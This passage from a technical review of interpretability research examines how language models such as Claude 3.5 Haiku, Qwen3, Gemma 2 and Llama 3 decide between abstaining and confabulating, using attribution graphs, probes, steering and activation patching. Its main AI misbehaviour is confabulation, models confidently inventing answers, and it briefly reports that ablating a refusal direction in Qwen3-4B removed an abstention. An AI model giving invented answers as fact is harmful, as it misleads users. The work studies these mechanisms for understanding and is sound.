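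1. Features that fire on almost any conversation between a user and an assistant activate a group that Lindsey and colleagues call "can't answer". This group fires when the assistant questions a user's premise or states that it lacks information.
2. The tokens of "Michael Batkin", together with a general feature for first names, activate features for unfamiliar names.
3. The features for unfamiliar names strengthen the "can't answer" group further.

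The first step doesn't require evidence that Batkin is unknown. Anthropic's blog post about the research, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, calls it counter-intuitive that Claude declines by default and answers only when something inhibits that default.

When the user asked the same question about Michael Jordan, his name activated features specific to him, which activated more general features for known entities and known answers. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, which were weaker than for Batkin or inactive. Claude answered "Basketball", and two pathways raised that word's score. One started from Jordan's name, and the other started from the word "sport" and raised the scores of sports in general. Chughtai and colleagues had found a similar combination of contributions in Pythia 2.8B.

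Some made-up numbers show how the parts of the circuit combine. Suppose the conversation format contributes 3 to the "can't answer" group and an unfamiliar name contributes another 2. For Batkin, the total is 5. For Jordan, the unfamiliar-name features are off and the known-answer features contribute −4, so the total is −1 and the group doesn't fire.

### Interventions in both directions

An attribution graph describes the substitute network, so Lindsey and colleagues tested their account by changing features in Claude itself. When they strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, Claude stopped apologising and named a sport, in one case chess. The question still determined the kind of answer, but the choice of sport seemed random.

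Weakening the known-answer features in the Jordan prompt had the opposite effect, though less reliably. Claude sometimes replied with a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified", which suggests uncertainty within the one-word limit.

Other interventions fit the account less well. Activating the unfamiliar-name features in the Jordan prompt was not enough to make Claude decline to answer. The interventions that did work needed strengths well above the features' activations on the original prompts. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have identified only part of the mechanism. The same concern applies to the steering experiments in Gemma 2.

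### A familiar name without the right answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku also gave a false answer without any intervention. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study, it said it could not confidently name a paper.

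The circuit worked the same way for Batson as for Batkin. The "can't answer" features were active, supported by two features that seem to represent unknown names, and the known-answer features were inactive. When the researchers activated the known-answer features, Claude invented a paper, and the effect grew as they increased the strength of the activation.

Several of the features that had fired for Jordan also fired for Karpathy, though more weakly, and suppressed the "can't answer" group. When the researchers inhibited these features substantially, the "can't answer" features became stronger and Claude eventually abstained. In the example with made-up numbers, the known-answer features might contribute −2.5 instead of −4. The "can't answer" total would then be 0.5, which may be too weak to outweigh the pathway that promotes paper titles.

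Lindsey and colleagues infer that Claude recognised the name and treated this as a sign that it could answer. Once it started answering, it made a reasonable guess, since Karpathy works on deep learning and the paper is one of the best known in that field. This would explain how a model can confabulate more readily about a familiar person than about a stranger.

It is less clear that the example shows missing knowledge. Lindsey and colleagues assume Claude did not know the answer, but they don't report rewording the question. Karpathy is a prominent researcher, so a different wording might have produced a real title. If so, the mistake would be a semantic illusion rather than a confabulation by Kim and colleagues' definition. The intervention shows only that the known-answer features kept Claude from abstaining.

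### What an attribution graph leaves out

Each graph covers a single prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their successes as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not that the same mechanisms operate in every similar case. They give no figure for how many of Claude's abstentions or inventions this circuit explains.

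The graphs also take attention patterns as given, so they can't show why a head attends to one word rather than another. In Gemma 2 2B, strengthening the latent for unknown names reduced attention to the name. If unfamiliar names have a similar effect in Claude, the graphs would not show it.

Another difficulty is that a graph normally includes only active features, so a suppressed feature is easy to miss unless a comparison between prompts reveals it. In the Jordan prompt, the important fact is that the "can't answer" features are weak or inactive. The researchers knew to look for them because they had compared the prompt with the one about Batkin.

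The transcoder also reproduces Claude's activations imperfectly, and even a perfect imitation could compute them by different steps. The interventions reduce this worry because they change the original model. But they change whole groups of features at once, so they are stronger evidence for the circuit's outline than for its individual connections.

### The same choice in three small open models

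A model may lack a fact because the fact concerns an event after the model's knowledge cutoff, or because the fact is older but too obscure for the model to have learned. Kazei built a set of 784 questions to separate these two cases. Many earlier tests combined easy questions about the past with questions about recent events, so a probe could seem to detect missing knowledge when it was only detecting a recent date.

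The questions cover science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 concern well-known facts from before the cutoff, 153 concern obscure facts from before the cutoff, and 488 concern later events. One of the obscure facts is who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. It was Rod Steiger, but Qwen3-1.7B confidently named another actor.

With its reasoning mode off, Qwen answered 235 questions correctly, got 402 wrong and abstained on 147. All the abstentions were on questions about events after the cutoff. On questions about earlier events, Qwen gave 156 wrong answers and didn't abstain even on facts that Kazei had classed as obscure, which accounted for 102 of those errors. Nearly every question about later events includes a year, so a recent date is a plausible trigger for abstention.

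These counts depend on labels from Qwen3-1.7B, which graded its own answers and those of the other two models. Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded Qwen's answers with web search and agreed on 87% of them, but classed 38 of the 147 abstentions as wrong answers. Some of those replies do make false claims. One states that the United States had no attorney general in February 2025, which is untrue but sounds like caution about a recent event.

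Of the questions about later events that each model failed to answer correctly, Qwen abstained on 37%, Gemma 2 2B on 55% and Llama 3.2 3B on 97.5%. Their overall accuracy was almost the same, between 30% and 32%, so the differences in abstention don't reflect differences in how many questions they could answer.

### Predicting an abstention before it begins

Kazei excluded correct answers and trained probes to predict whether the model would abstain or answer wrongly. The probes used activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer. Kazei calls all the wrong answers confabulations, although the model may have known the right answer in some cases.

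A probe could succeed at this by detecting the year or topic in the question, so Kazei compared each probe with four classifiers that had no access to the activations. The first used the words of the question. The second used simple properties such as the question's length and any year in it, the third added the subject area, and the fourth also added the category, such as "obscure". The table gives the accuracy of the best of these classifiers and of the probe at its best layer. The first column shows the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome.

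| Model | More common outcome | Best text classifier | Probe | Margin over text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | 7.4 points |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.6% | 67.6% | 83.9% | 16.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.9% | 93.6% | 95.8% | 2.2 points |

For Qwen, the margin was 9.6 points when Kazei used only questions about later events, so the probe does more than separate old questions from new ones. For Llama, the margin was no larger than the variation between data splits. Llama abstained on so many of the questions it failed that always predicting an abstention left little room for improvement. In balanced samples from two older collections of factual questions, Llama's probe beat the text classifiers by 18 points on PopQA and 25 points on TriviaQA.

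Choosing the best of many layers inflates the margins, but too little to explain the results for Qwen and Gemma. In a related test with shuffled labels, the margin exceeded 1.3 points only 5% of the time. The choice of grader matters more. With Gemini's labels, the lead of Qwen's probe over the word-based classifier fell from 7.7 points to 3.9.

Even a large margin wouldn't show that a model has assessed its own knowledge. Kazei notes that abstaining is the model's own decision, so the late-layer activations that help produce that decision must contain some sign of it. Under greedy decoding, the prompt also fully determines the reply, so a good enough text classifier could match any probe, and the margin measures what four simple classifiers missed.

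### Pushing the model towards abstention

Qwen's abstentions nearly always begin with words like "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei looked for a direction that produces such an opening and found three candidates. The first came from the probe, the second was an SAE latent that fired on every abstention, and the third came from optimising a vector to make these openings more likely. The angles between the three directions ranged from 50 to 81 degrees.

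It may seem odd that directions so far apart can have the same effect, but the way a model scores tokens explains it. Let $h$ be the activations after the last layer, and let $u_t$ be the vector that determines the score of token $t$. A push of strength $\alpha$ along $v$ changes the lead of "As" over a competing token $t$ to

$$\frac{(u_{\text{As}} - u_t)\cdot h + \alpha\,(u_{\text{As}} - u_t)\cdot v}{\rho}$$

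where $\rho$ is a positive number from the model's final normalisation step. If $(u_{\text{As}} - u_t)\cdot v$ is positive, a large enough $\alpha$ always makes "As" overtake $t$. Many directions meet this condition, even if they have little else in common. A direction for which this product is half as large needs twice the push. Qwen's latent and its optimised direction in fact needed much smaller pushes than the probe direction did.

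Kazei applied the push once, at the last token of the prompt, to 30 questions from each group of original replies. The table shows the results for the probe direction. Push strength is relative to the average length of the activations, and a negative push points away from abstention.

| Push | Wrong answers that now open like an abstention | Wrong answers that become full abstentions | Abstentions that remain abstentions | Correct answers that remain correct |
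|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 0% | 10% | 17% | 93% |
| −0.3 | 3% | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| 0 | 10% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 13% | 100% | 87% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 30% | 100% | 57% |
| 1.8 | 100% | 30% | 100% | 53% |

At 0.9, almost all the wrong answers opened like abstentions, but only 30% became full abstentions. In most of the others, the model still gave an answer. For example, Qwen originally named Luis Llosa as the director of the film *Emilia Pérez*, which Jacques Audiard directed. After the push, it began with "As of 2024" and named Miguel Ángel Martínez.

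The other two directions also turned at most 30% of these wrong answers into full abstentions. Kazei then forced the first word of the answer without changing the activations. Forcing "As" produced abstentions in 37% of cases, and forcing "No" in 27%. With only 30 questions, an observed rate of 30% is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 49%, so small differences between the methods could easily be missed.

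Kazei takes the similar rates as a sign that the push acts entirely through the first token. In Qwen, this had to be true because Kazei applied the push after the last layer, whose output is used only to score the next token. When the model produces later tokens, its attention heads use information from the inputs to each layer, which the push did not change. The experiment shows that an abstaining opening often doesn't lead to an abstention, but it can't show whether a change at an earlier layer would have a more lasting effect.

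The push in Gemma 2 2B was applied at layer 19 of 26, so later layers could respond to it. A push about six times the length of the activations turned 87% of wrong answers into abstentions. Pushes of 0.31 and 0.92 times that length turned 30% and 40% into abstentions, compared with 3% to 20% for two random directions. The result for Llama is unclear, partly because only 12 of its wrong answers were about later events. Very strong pushes in either direction also increased abstention, so the size of the push probably mattered more than its direction.

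Pushing Qwen away from abstention at −1.2 turned 77% of its abstentions into wrong answers and only about 7% into correct ones. Qwen had therefore seldom abstained when it had usable knowledge of the answer. Most of its originally correct answers stayed correct under the same push, so the direction seems to control how the reply begins rather than whether the model can recall a fact.

### The search for a confabulation feature

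Kazei also searched a public SAE for Qwen with 32,768 latents. Several fired much more on abstentions than on wrong answers, and together they suggested a formal, apologetic or hedging style. The latent that most strongly favours "As" fired on all the abstentions but also on 49% of the wrong answers, so the model doesn't always abstain when this latent fires.

No similar latent stood out for confabulation. The latent that best distinguished wrong answers from correct ones responded to words about winning awards. It fired on 22% of wrong answers and 1% of correct ones, and most strongly on questions about old winners of the Academy Award for Best Picture, which Qwen often got wrong. Kazei concludes that confabulation in Qwen is the ordinary process of answering, run without the necessary fact.

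The search covered only the output of the last layer. The SAE was also trained on the base model's activations, and it reproduced only about half of the variation in the chat model's activations. A confabulation feature could exist in an earlier layer or in the half that the SAE did not reproduce.

Claude's circuit is another reason to expect no feature specific to confabulation. When Claude chose the wrong paper for Karpathy, the known-answer features that were active had also been active when it correctly answered the question about Jordan. If a model gives true and invented answers through the same pathway, there may be no such feature for an SAE to find.

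### Two defaults

Kazei argues that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default unless a cue interrupts it, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku abstains by default unless recognition suppresses the abstention.

Part of this contrast depends on the choice of description. Let $K$ be 1 if the model recognises a name and 0 if it doesn't, and let $U = 1 - K$. If $b$ is the tendency to abstain in a conversation and recognition lowers it by $s$, then

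$$b - sK = (b - s) + sU$$

One explanation is that recognition suppresses abstention, and another is that unfamiliarity triggers it. Both predict the same behaviour, so researchers have to look inside the model to find out which features control abstention.

The two accounts make different predictions for questions that contain neither a familiar name nor another cue to abstain. A model with Claude's circuit should abstain, whereas a model that works as Kazei describes Qwen should invent an answer. PopQA is a good test because it asks about real entities of varying popularity, and most of its questions were too difficult for Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-1.7B. Llama abstained on 63% of them and Qwen on 1.7%. On TriviaQA, the rates were 31.5% and 1.2%.

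Llama thus resembles Claude, as Kazei suggests. Kazei's totals imply that, of the 57 older questions Llama failed in the main experiment, it abstained on 25 and answered 32 incorrectly, so it doesn't abstain only when the date is recent.

Kazei also groups Gemma 2 with Claude, based on Ferrando and colleagues' experiments, but the evidence is weak. Gemma 2 2B abstained on only a handful of questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. Without steering, it abstained on only a third of Che and Li's questions about unknown entities. Gemma does react to unfamiliar names, but it usually answers anyway.

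The cue in Qwen may also be broader than a recent date. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, took ordinary factual questions and replaced the real entity in each with a fictional one of the same type. They computed a difference-in-means direction from 64 such pairs and used it to steer Qwen3-4B on 128 others. Adding the direction in some middle layers increased abstention on the fictional entities and subtracting it reduced abstention, so the unsteered model must have abstained on some of these questions but not all. The effects were nearly the same with the model's reasoning mode on and off.

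Itai and colleagues drew their questions from a general collection and did not focus on recent events. In Kazei's tests, the same Qwen3-4B abstained on only 1.6% of PopQA questions, which are about real entities. Fictional names may stand out to Qwen more than real but obscure ones do, although the two studies also used different questions and graders.

One example from Itai and colleagues also links this kind of abstention to the refusal of harmful requests. When they asked Qwen3-4B who plays a nonexistent character in the film *When We First Met*, it expressed uncertainty. After they subtracted a direction computed from harmful and harmless requests, the model invented an actress called Emily Lacey. The most effective directions for the two kinds of refusal overlap only a little, with a cosine similarity of 0.19.

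### Abstention as a late correction

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the default in ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured the model's preference just before the reply begins:

$$\Delta = \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_t - \max_{t \in \mathcal{A}} z_t$$

Here $z_t$ is the score of token $t$, $\mathcal{A}$ contains tokens that typically begin an abstention, and $\mathcal{C}$ contains all other tokens. If $\Delta$ is positive, the scores favor answering. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of $\Delta$ matched whether the full reply was an answer or an abstention.

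They then added up the contributions of individual attention heads and MLPs, layer by layer. On unanswerable questions, the contributions favoured answering through the first 80% of the layers, even when the model went on to abstain. When it did abstain, $\Delta$ fell sharply in the remaining layers. On average, $\Delta$ stayed positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, so the late correction was often too weak.

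This pattern resembles Kazei's account of Qwen, and the ten models include versions of Llama and Gemma. But it doesn't rule out a circuit like Claude's. The contributions show where the scores of the output tokens change, which can be many layers after the computation that causes the change. If an early feature recognises a name and suppresses a "can't answer" feature, the effect on the scores may still appear in the last layers.

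An ablation also complicates the idea of an early push to answer. Nguyen and colleagues removed a small set of components that they call commitment-promoting. This changed 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% in the other direction, although it should have made the models more cautious. They had selected components that favour answering more on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, so the set may include some that help the model distinguish between the two.

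The questions also differ from those about unknown names. One of the three collections contains questions with no definitive answer. The other two pair each question with a passage that lacks the information needed to answer it, so a model could recognise every name in the question and still have to abstain.

### Post-training, size or method

Size doesn't explain why Qwen and Llama behave so differently. Llama 3.2 3B is between the two Qwen3 models in size, but it abstained on 63% of PopQA questions and they each abstained on less than 2%. Size may still matter over a wider range, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is presumably much larger than any of these models. Nguyen and colleagues found that larger models generally distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions better than smaller ones of the same family. Being better at this could reduce errors without changing what a model does by default.

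Post-training is the best-supported explanation, partly because Claude, with the same size and weights, guessed a sport for Batkin when continuing plain text but abstained when replying as an assistant. Post-training teaches a model to behave as an assistant, so it probably also created the link between the conversation format and the "can't answer" features. Kang and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They changed Llama 2 7B's default response to unfamiliar questions by changing only the labels or rewards in fine-tuning.

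Kazei suggests that Llama's behaviour comes from its post-training. According to the developers' report, Llama 3's post-training included examples of declining to answer questions that the model had previously answered confidently but incorrectly. Kazei found no equivalent in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the families also differ in their pretraining data and other aspects of training. Kazei proposes varying the post-training within one model family, which would be a much better test.

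Differences in method probably explain some of the apparent disagreement about mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues followed features through all layers of a model on a few questions about people. Kazei's SAE covered only the final layer, and the abstentions studied with it all concerned recent events. A feature that recognises a name in a middle layer and suppresses abstention would be hard to find with that setup. But the choice of method can't explain why Llama abstained much more often than Qwen on the same questions, because comparing their abstention rates doesn't require access to their activations.

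Researchers can now trace circuits in open models with similar tools, such as *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), a public software library that has worked with models of up to 14 billion parameters. They could compare the chat versions of Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 directly by asking both about the same invented and obscure names, without recent dates. If Llama has Claude's default, its features for declining should be active until it recognises a name, then weaken. In Qwen, these features should stay mostly inactive even for names it doesn't recognise.

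## Whether the model relies on these features

Steering with the unknown-entity latent makes Gemma 2 2B abstain, but this doesn't show that the model uses the latent when it abstains on its own. Strong steering can trigger computations that ordinary inputs never do. Che and Li therefore tested the latents at values that occur on real questions. These values accounted for little of the difference in abstention between known and unknown names.

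### How an edit can mislead

Suppose a later part of a model responds to a reading $z$ along some direction with strength $\max(0, z - 10)$, and this response makes the model abstain. If ordinary prompts give readings between 0 and 8, the response to them is always zero, so the model's normal abstentions must have another cause. Steering that raises the reading to 60 would still produce a response of 50 and many abstentions. Steering can therefore cause abstention through a direction that the model doesn't rely on to abstain on ordinary prompts.

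The published steering of Gemma 2 2B goes far beyond the natural range. Che and Li measured the unknown latent at the last token of the name in 400 questions about unknown entities, before applying the SAE's threshold. The median reading was 4.8 and the highest was 31.7. Adding one unit of the latent's direction raises the reading by 0.2825, so a push of strength 400 raises it by

$$400 \times 0.2825 = 113.0$$

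This takes the median to 117.8, nearly four times the highest natural reading.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that almost surely no prompt can produce the activations that steering produces. There are only countably many prompts, so they can produce only countably many activations, and a push from one of these has zero probability of landing exactly on another. But the theorem covers small pushes as well as large ones and gives no estimate of how far the steered activations are from the nearest natural ones, so the size of the push still matters.

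Edits that copy natural values can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that turns an input $x$ into three numbers and then into an output:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output always equals $x$, and the signal passes only through $h_3$. The first number does not affect the output. The second would, but it is always zero.

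Now take the reading along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from a run with $x = 5$ and copy it into a run with $x = 1$. The readings are $5/\sqrt{2}$ and $1/\sqrt{2}$, so the edit adds

$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{2}}\,v = (2, 2, 0)$$

to $(1, 0, 1)$. The result is $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as if the input had been 5. The edit worked by turning a difference in $h_1$, which the output ignores, into a change in $h_2$, which the network normally leaves at zero.

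Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, in a task where the model chooses between two names. Copying one learned direction in an MLP reduced the correct name's lead by 47%, whereas copying all of that MLP's activations increased it by 8%.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how copying a part can have a larger effect than copying the whole. To a first approximation, the effects of copying perpendicular parts add up to the effect of copying everything, so a part has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the small network, copying along $v$ raises the output by 4, copying along $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ lowers it by 4, and copying $h_3$ raises it by 4. These effects add up to 4, which is also the effect of copying all three numbers.

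Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing every partial edit with a copy of the whole state. They also show that training directions to have a large effect tends to select exaggerated ones. This is less of a concern for the entity latents and differences in means, because researchers choose them from the activations rather than from the effect of an edit.

### From association to use

Che and Li distinguish four claims about a feature, each of which needs its own evidence. The table states them for abstention.

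| Claim | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The feature differs between known and unknown names | Separation on names not used to choose the feature |
| Control | Changing the feature changes abstention | Steering, with a check of how far it leaves the natural range |
| Sufficiency | The feature's natural values can produce the usual difference in abstention | Installation |
| Use | The model's own abstentions depend on the feature | Removal or downstream rescue |

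Installation and removal are forms of activation patching that copy only one feature's value. Che and Li match each question about a known entity with a similar question about an unknown one. Let $A_{ku}$ be the share of questions about known entities on which the model abstains when the feature has the value from the matching question about an unknown entity. The first letter stands for the kind of entity in the question, and the second for the kind that the feature's value comes from. $A_{kk}$ and $A_{uu}$ are therefore the abstention rates without any edit, and the natural contrast is the difference between them:

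$$\Delta = A_{uu} - A_{kk}$$

Installation copies the unknown name's value into the question about the known name. Removal does the opposite. Each score divides the resulting change in abstention by the natural contrast:

$$\text{installation} = \frac{A_{ku} - A_{kk}}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{removal} = \frac{A_{uu} - A_{uk}}{\Delta}$$

Suppose a model abstains on 20% of questions about known names and 60% of questions about unknown ones, a contrast of 40 points. If installing a feature raises the 20% to 30%, it transfers $10/40 = 0.25$ of the contrast. If removing the feature lowers the 60% to 56%, it eliminates $4/40 = 0.1$. A feature that fully explained the difference would score 1 on both measures.

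In downstream rescue, Che and Li make an edit to an earlier layer that lowers abstention on unknown names, then restore the feature's original value in a later layer while leaving the earlier edit in place. If the edit lowers abstention from 60% to 40% and the restoration brings it back to 45%, the restoration has reversed 5 points of a 20-point drop, so the rescue score is $5/20 = 0.25$. Either removal or rescue can show that the model uses a feature, so Che and Li take the larger of the two scores.

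### The Gemma latents at natural values

Che and Li confirmed association and control for the latents that Ferrando and colleagues had found, with AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.745. Steering raised the abstention rate from 33% to 79%. The model switched from answering to abstaining on 197 of the 400 questions, and from abstaining to answering on 13.

They then set the unknown latent to either a natural or a high target value on 400 other questions about unknown entities, editing only the last token of each name. The natural target was near the 95th percentile of ordinary readings, and the high target was the value that the published steering reaches.

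| Setting | Reading | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 4.8 (median) | 37.0% |
| Natural target | 15.5 | 38.5% |
| High target | 117.8 | 49.0% |

The natural target changed abstention by only 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. The high target's effect was 10.5 points larger.

These results don't show that the high target activated a dormant pathway. If the effect were proportional to the size of the push, the 12-point increase from the high target would imply

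$$12 \times \frac{15.5 - 4.8}{117.8 - 4.8} \approx 1.1$$

points for the natural target, close to the 1.5 that Che and Li observed. A weak effect that grows steadily could therefore explain both results. Whatever the reason, raising the latent within its natural range at this token hardly affects abstention.

An average can also hide differences between individual questions. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) reports the effects of steering features that predict errors in multiple-choice answers. The average effect grew with steering strength, but the effect grew consistently in only 51.8% of 8,256 feature-question pairs, compared with 46.6% for random features.

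Installation is a more direct test because it starts from names the model knows. Che and Li used 148 pairs of questions. Gemma abstained on 45 of the questions about known entities and 86 of those about unknown ones, a difference of 41.

| Latent | Installation | 95% interval | Removal | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0.12 | −0.10 to 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.12 to 0.29 |
| Known | 0.05 | −0.15 to 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.00 to 0.39 |

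Installing the unknown latent's values created 13 abstentions and removed 8, a net gain of 5 out of 41. All four intervals include zero, but they are wide enough that a latent could account for a quarter or a third of the contrast. The experiment therefore makes a dominant role for the latents unlikely but doesn't rule out a smaller one.

As a positive control, Che and Li set a separate refusal direction to a natural value, which raised refusals by 29 points. So small edits within the natural range can have large effects in Gemma 2 2B.

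### Copying a familiar name's activations

People can refer to the same entity by a common name or a rare alias. For example, a question about a video game's genre can call the game "Battlefield Play4Free" or "BFP4F". Che and Li compared 500 such pairs, and Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. The known latent was also higher, so it might have caused the better answers.

To test this, they asked each question with the rare alias and copied activations from the version with the common name. Copying the full residual stream at the edited position raised accuracy by 10.6 points, nearly the whole gain. Copying only the known latent's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 1.6.

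This shows that editing a single position can transfer the advantage of a familiar name, and that the known latent alone doesn't provide it. But the full state also contains information about which game the name refers to, and perhaps its genre. If the model had failed to retrieve the genre from the letters "BFP4F", a feature that only marks a name as familiar couldn't supply it. The latent could therefore fail this test and still help the model decide whether to answer.

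### Different results for broader directions

A single latent is a narrow representation of whether a name is known. Che and Li also computed a difference in means between known and unknown names for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They call these directions dense because each can combine many features. They again applied the edits only to the last token of the name. The table shows the number of abstentions.

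| Questions and edit | Llama 3.1 8B (400 pairs) | Gemma 2 2B (148 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Known names, no edit | 120 | 45 |
| Known names, with values from unknown names | 280 | 56 |
| Unknown names, no edit | 299 | 86 |
| Unknown names, with values from known names | 287 | 61 |
| **Installation** | **0.89** | **0.27** |
| **Removal** | **0.07** | **0.61** |

In Llama, installing the direction's values produces nearly the usual level of abstention, but removing them has little effect. In Gemma, removing them eliminates more than half of the contrast, but installing them has a much smaller effect.

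Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe two simple arrangements that produce opposite results of this kind. Suppose that two signals, A and B, are both off for known names and both on for unknown names. If either signal is enough to make the model abstain, turning on A for a known name causes an abstention, but turning off A for an unknown name changes nothing because B is still on. Installation succeeds and removal fails, as in Llama. If the model needs both signals to abstain, turning on A alone for a known name has no effect, and turning off A for an unknown name stops the abstention, which is closer to the result in Gemma.

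The downstream rescue results fit this explanation for Gemma but not for Llama. If Gemma needs both signals, restoring one should recover few of the abstentions that the earlier edit removed, and it recovered only 2 of 22. If either signal is enough in Llama, restoring one should recover most of the lost abstentions, but it recovered only 13 of 50, a score of 0.26. The earlier edit must have affected abstention partly by a route that bypasses the direction, so two interchangeable signals can't fully explain the Llama result.

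Llama's high installation score also does not establish what the direction represents, because a difference in means may capture more than the model's knowledge of the names.

### Possible defences of the latents

If the activations contain the same information in several places, removing one copy may have no effect. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of activations $h = (y, y)$, which store a value $y$ twice. Deleting the first copy leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can still read $y$ from the second.

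Jiang tested this in small models that tracked quantities such as the depth of nested brackets. After Jiang deleted one probe direction, a newly trained probe was within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. Jiang then kept deleting directions until no linear probe did better than chance. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their relative accuracy, compared with less than 3% when random sets of directions of the same size were deleted. A model can therefore depend strongly on the information even if deleting one direction has little effect.

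The unknown latent scored low on both the removal and installation tests. Redundancy would explain the low removal score, but if any copy is enough, installing one should work. A requirement for several signals at once would explain the weak installation, but then removing one of them should have a strong effect.

**Compensation by later layers.** *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disable one attention layer, another can compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such repair in individual attention heads too, but it was imperfect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70% for the compensated share of a component's effect. If that figure also held for abstention, the unknown latent's removal score of 0.07 would correspond to an uncompensated effect of about

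$$\frac{0.07}{1 - 0.7} \approx 0.23$$

This is a rough illustration because the 70% refers to token scores rather than abstention rates. It suggests that compensation could hide a moderate effect but probably not a dominant one. Compensation also doesn't explain the weak installation result, since installation doesn't disable anything.

A test that edits a feature at only one token may miss much of what the feature does. The published steering raised abstention by 46 points when it changed every token from the name to the end of the prompt. Setting the same high value at the name alone raised abstention by 12 points, though on a different set of questions. Similarly, in Che and Li's refusal control, setting the refusal direction to zero at one token and layer lowered refusals by 5 points, while removing it at every layer and position lowered them by 45.

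The best evidence for a defence of this kind is Ferrando and colleagues' orthogonalisation experiment, which sharply reduced Gemma's abstention on unknown entities. But the edit affected every token, so the experiment doesn't show that abstention depends on the latent's value at the name.

The single-token objection also applies less well to Llama, where installing the dense direction at one token transferred 0.89 of the contrast.

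The concept may be spread over many latents. If ten latents each contributed a tenth of the contrast, installing or removing any one of them would give a score of 0.1. The unknown latent's scores of 0.12 and 0.07 fit this pattern, although the intervals are too wide to confirm it. The dense direction in Gemma also supports this explanation, because its removal score on the same 148 pairs was 0.61 (interval 0.46 to 0.77), and that interval doesn't overlap with either latent's. Gemma therefore seems to depend on a broader difference between known and unknown names that the published latents only partly capture.

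An SAE latent labelled with a concept may not match the direction that controls the model's behaviour on that concept. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla decomposed steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B. The corresponding SAE features ranked among a vector's top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases. A weak result for one latent is therefore only limited evidence that the model does not rely on the concept in its label.

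Che and Li also tested a set of 147 latents that passed. Earlier researchers had found that these latents help Pythia 70M, a very small model, match a verb to a singular or plural subject. Together, the latents scored 0.95 on installation, 0.95 on removal and 0.88 on rescue. SAE latents can therefore account for almost all of a behaviour when researchers edit enough of them.

Grammar is an easier case than names, because the two sentences in each pair differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, while two names can differ in many ways. An editing method that matched the requested latent values more precisely lowered the installation score to 0.80 and the rescue score to 0.56, because it changed the rest of the residual stream differently.

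A fairer test of the entity latents would set many of them at once, to values they take naturally, at every token that the published steering changes. Copying the whole residual stream at those tokens would show how much of the contrast any such edit could transfer at most.

### A replication in a larger model

In Vicentino's replication in Qwen3.6-27B, the best latent detected unknown names fairly well, but steering it did not improve calibration (how well the model's abstentions match what it knows).

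Removing 200 latents, 0.3% of the dictionary, had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations away from that of removing random sets of the same size. When Vicentino had Claude check the answers about known entities, more of them were wrong and none were correct. The share of responses that were neither correct nor wrong had fallen from 30% to 23%, so the model gave more answers, but the additional ones were false. The size of the effect alone therefore doesn't show that the latents form a mechanism that matches abstention to knowledge.

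The comparison with random latents showed that the chosen latents affected Qwen's answers, but not that Qwen uses them to judge whether it knows an entity. The latents could also help Qwen recall facts, and removing them would then cause errors even if they played no part in the decision to abstain.

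## Familiarity with a name and knowledge of facts

A signal that separates known names from unknown ones may measure something other than knowledge. It could reflect what the model can recall about the entity, but it could also reflect how often the name appeared in training, or only how the name or the question looks, such as an odd spelling.

These properties usually go together. A famous footballer's name is frequent in the training text, looks like a real name and comes with facts that the model can recall. A good AUROC therefore can't decide between the readings. Suppose that 80% of a model's known names are frequent in its training text, compared with 20% of its unknown ones, and that a latent fires on every frequent name and on no others. If ties count as half, its AUROC is

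$$0.8 \times 0.8 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8) = 0.80$$

This score falls between those of the two Gemma latents, even though the hypothetical latent responds only to how frequent a name is. It would score 0.5 if tested only on frequent names.

### Cases that separate the readings

The readings make different predictions for unusual names and questions. The table shows how strong a "known" signal should be on each reading.

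| Case | Recall | Exposure | Surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous name, obscure fact | Weak if the model lacks the fact | Strong | Strong |
| Near-miss spelling of a famous name | Strong if the model still finds the facts | Weak, unless the misspelling is common | Weak if the spelling looks odd |
| Invented but plausible name | Weak | Weak | Strong |
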